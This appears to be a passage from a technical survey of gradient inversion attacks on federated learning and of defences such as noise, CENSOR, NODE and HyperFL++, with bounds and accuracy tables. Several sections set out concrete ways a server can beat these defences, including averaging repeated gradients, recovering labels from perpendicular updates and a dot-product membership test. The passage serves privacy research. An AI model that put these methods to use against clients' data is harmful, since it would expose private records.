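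The attacker doesn't need much data. The trained attack did nearly as well with 5,000 training images as with 50,000, and with 500 it still did better than the two searches. When the attacker had only images from classes the client didn't have, Wu and colleagues generated extra training images with similar frequency patterns, and the error was 0.029. On sentences for a BERT classifier with noise of 0.001, the trained attack recovered 54% of the tokens in the right place, compared with 5% for an attack that searched for a matching gradient.

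These results are consistent with differential privacy. If clients had also clipped their gradients to a length of 1, noise of 0.1 would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 98 for a single gradient. The attack shows that noise at this level protects very little, even though older attacks fail against it.

Wu and colleagues attacked one gradient at a time. If a client sends the same gradient repeatedly, the server could average the noisy copies and train its reconstruction network for the lower noise level. If the global model changes, the server has to train a new reconstruction network, which took about an hour and a half in the image tests.

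An attacker can also reduce noise by averaging within a single update. In *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025), the attacked model has an extra structure with many biases that all receive the same gradient from a record. The client adds different noise to each copy of this gradient, so the average of the copies has much less noise. The attacker then divides the weight gradient by this average to recover the record.

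Clipping the whole gradient limits this trick. Suppose the L2 norm is clipped to 1 and the structure makes 100 copies of one value. Each copy can be at most 0.1, because all of them share the bound. Averaging the copies cuts the noise to a tenth, but the signal is also at most a tenth of what a single value could reach. The attacker therefore gains nothing from the copies, and a privacy guarantee that includes enough noise still holds.

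### Noise that slows training

Noise can have a side effect that helps attackers. Reconstruction works best on barely trained models, and noise keeps a model in that state for longer. Yue and colleagues describe this with a bound on the reconstruction error in round $k$, for a fellow client that attacks the global delta:

$$\text{RMSE}_k \le \min\left\{ O\left(a_k \sqrt{f(w_0) - f(w_{k+1})} + b_k \sigma + e_0\right),\ \frac{2v}{\sqrt{p}} \right\}$$

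RMSE is the typical pixel error, $f$ is the training loss, $\sigma$ is the noise level, $e_0$ is the largest error at the start, $v$ is the length of each image as a vector, and $p$ is the number of pixels. The factor $a_k$ grows with the square root of the round number, and $b_k$ grows in proportion to the round number. More noise raises the second term, but it also makes the loss fall less, which lowers the first term.

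This is an upper bound on the attacker's error, so it does not guarantee the clients any protection. It also becomes uninformative as training goes on, because the final term is the largest possible error between two images of length $v$.

The experiments used ten clients, batches of 100 images of digits or clothing, and five local steps. During the first 20 rounds, stronger noise led to lower reconstruction errors than no noise. Later, the strongest noise hindered the attack. The attacker produced its guesses with a pretrained image model, so some of the early drop in error could come from more typical-looking images rather than more accurate copies.

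Yue and colleagues' attacker can also slow training. It sent its updates with the signs reversed, which cut the global model's accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1% and produced better reconstructions. Noise from the other clients can add to this effect.

### The cost in accuracy

Client-side noise greatly reduces accuracy in small federations. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with 20 clients for 200 rounds, with $\varepsilon = 4$ for the private methods. CENTAUR and PPSGD add noise but keep part of each model on the client. The table gives test accuracy.

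| Dataset | No noise | FedAvg with noise | CENTAUR | PPSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 72.8% | 35.1% | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| Pictures of clothing | 85.7% | 59.9% | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 70.0% | 29.1% | 50.9% | 52.2% |

The more clients take part in each round, the smaller the noise is relative to the average delta. By the accounting formula, a total $\varepsilon$ of 4 for a client that takes part in all 200 rounds requires noise on each parameter with a standard deviation of about 18 times the clipping bound. For the CIFAR-10 network, which has 106,400 parameters, if each of 20 clients adds this much noise, the noise in the average is about 1,300 times as long as the longest possible average delta. If the noise is added once to the sum instead, it is about 300 times as long. With 10,000 clients per round and noise still added once, it is 0.6 times as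 long.

That favours networks of phones over a handful of hospitals. In 2022, Google announced that it had used DP-FTRL to train a Spanish next-word model for Gboard, its phone keyboard, with a client-level $\rho$ of 0.81. By the formula above, this is an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.9 at a failure probability of $10^{-5}$. The server added the noise, so the guarantee limited what people could learn from the models but did not limit what the server could see.

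Operators can also choose noise that defeats known attacks without giving a useful differential privacy guarantee. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) tested a noise level of 0.004 on CIFAR-10. The noise lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 85.1% and cut the SSIM of reconstructions from the strongest attack, the generative method CI-Net, from 0.99 to 0.29. But even if averaging over the batch of 16 divides each record's influence by 16, this noise gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 200 for a single step.

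The protection from noise may not last over many rounds. If a client sent the same gradient 16 times with a noise level of 0.004, averaging would reduce the noise to 0.001, a level at which CI-Net still reached an SSIM of 0.94.

### Hiding the gradient without a privacy budget

Because adding noise lowers accuracy, researchers have looked for changes to the update that hinder attackers more than they hinder training. CENSOR and two designs from November 2026 reportedly lower accuracy much less than noise does.

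| Defence | What the client sends | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, without and with the defence | Example of the effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENSOR | A random update at right angles to its gradient | About 86% for both | ImageNet photographs: 21.4 dB to 13.3 dB |
| NODE | Its gradient plus noise at right angles to it | 91.2% and 89.3% | CIFAR-10: SSIM 0.99 to 0.08 |
| HyperFL++ | Parameters of a network that generates the model | 70.0% and 71.8% | CIFAR-10: 16.2 dB to 8.3 dB |

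CENSOR generates 20 random updates, makes each layer of each update perpendicular to the corresponding layer of the true gradient, and rescales it to the same length. The client then sends the update that lowers its loss the most. Zhang and colleagues intend CENSOR mainly for the first few epochs, when most attacks work best.

If the loss is convex, a step perpendicular to the gradient cannot reduce it. Ren and Zhang report an error in CENSOR's code that gives the updates, which are meant to be perpendicular, a positive cosine with the true gradient. When they corrected the error, they found that training might no longer succeed.

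The published algorithm can also leave a gradient unprotected. It starts with the true gradient as the best update so far and replaces it only if a random update lowers the loss. If none of the 20 random updates does, the client sends the true gradient. If this happens in even one round, a server that stores every round has an unprotected gradient to attack.

Even successful perpendicular updates leak information, because each one reveals a direction perpendicular to the true gradient. Suppose a client repeats its gradient, and the algorithm treats the ten biases of the last layer as a separate layer. After nine rounds, the server knows nine independent directions perpendicular to the true bias gradient, so the gradient must lie along the one remaining line. The update has the same length as the true gradient, so only the sign is unknown. For a single record, exactly one of the ten entries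 must be negative, which determines the sign and reveals the label.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence. The attacker applied the defence's random procedure to its own guesses many times and averaged the results, but this hardly changed the reconstructions. The attack averaged simulated updates and did not combine the updates a client sends in different rounds.

**NODE**, the method by Ren and Zhang, keeps part of the true gradient so that training can make progress. The client draws a random vector, removes the part along its gradient, scales the rest and adds it to the gradient. It chooses the scale so that the cosine between the true and the sent gradient is a fixed number $\alpha$, such as 0.1. NODE's noise therefore shrinks with the gradient, while ordinary noise stays the same size and dominates late in training, when gradients are small.

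Ren and Zhang tested five attacks on single gradients, and none of them combined rounds. If a client repeats its gradient $T$ times, the random parts average out while the true part stays, and the cosine rises to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1/\alpha^2 - 1)/T}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, averaging 100 copies raises the cosine from 0.1 to 0.71. With $\alpha = 0.2$, 24 copies are enough to reach 0.71. In Ren and Zhang's tests, CI-Net reached an SSIM of 0.96 when the cosine was 0.7. However, their clients used mini-batches, whose gradients differ from step to step. Averaging in this way requires a client that uses all its data for each gradient and a global model that stays fixed.

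Ren and Zhang also claim that NODE has the same privacy budget as ordinary noise of a certain size. Their proof compares the size of the noise but not its shape, and the shape matters. If the true gradient is $(2, 0, 0)$, the first entry of the sent gradient is always exactly 2, because the noise has no component in that direction. An attacker who knows the rest of the batch and suspects a certain record can compute the gradient $g$ that the record would produce. If the suspicion is right, the sent gradient $g'$ satisfies

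$$g \cdot g' = \lVert g \rVert^2$$

exactly. A wrong candidate would almost never pass this test. One round can therefore confirm a record with near certainty, which a meaningful privacy budget would rule out.

Their separate lower bound on the reconstruction error doesn't close this gap, because it applies to an attacker who looks for an image whose gradient equals the altered one, not to one who allows for the noise or averages it away.

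In **HyperFL++**, by Guo and colleagues, each client has a private list of numbers, called an embedding, and a hypernetwork that turns it into the parameters of the client's feature extractor. The feature extractor processes the image, and a private classifier then assigns the label. The client compresses and sends only the hypernetwork's parameters, so the message is smaller than in ordinary FedAvg.

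Guo and colleagues argue that a server can't invert the update without the embedding and the classifier. They tested this with one attack, the cosine search from 2020, on single gradients from 50 images. HyperFL++ also beat plain FedAvg in accuracy, partly because each client gets a model adapted to its own data.

The separation between the update and the data is weaker than it looks, at least without the compression. Let $h$ be the hidden values that the hypernetwork computes from the embedding, and $\theta$ the feature extractor's parameters. If the last layer of the hypernetwork is linear with weights $\varphi$, so that $\theta = \varphi^\top h$, the chain rule gives

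$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = h \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}$$

If $h = (1, 2)$ and the feature extractor's gradient is $(3, 5)$, the rows of the hypernetwork's gradient are $(3, 5)$ and $(6, 10)$. Both rows are multiples of the gradient that the client meant to hide, and both columns are multiples of $h$, so the server can find the direction of each but not its scale. The compression in HyperFL++ gives the server only certain combinations of these numbers, which makes the calculation harder.

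The classifier remains private, like the user embedding in a federated recommender. An attack on the recommender used gradients from later steps to make up for the missing embedding. Guo and colleagues didn't test such an attack, although a client that reuses its images would give the server the extra gradients required.
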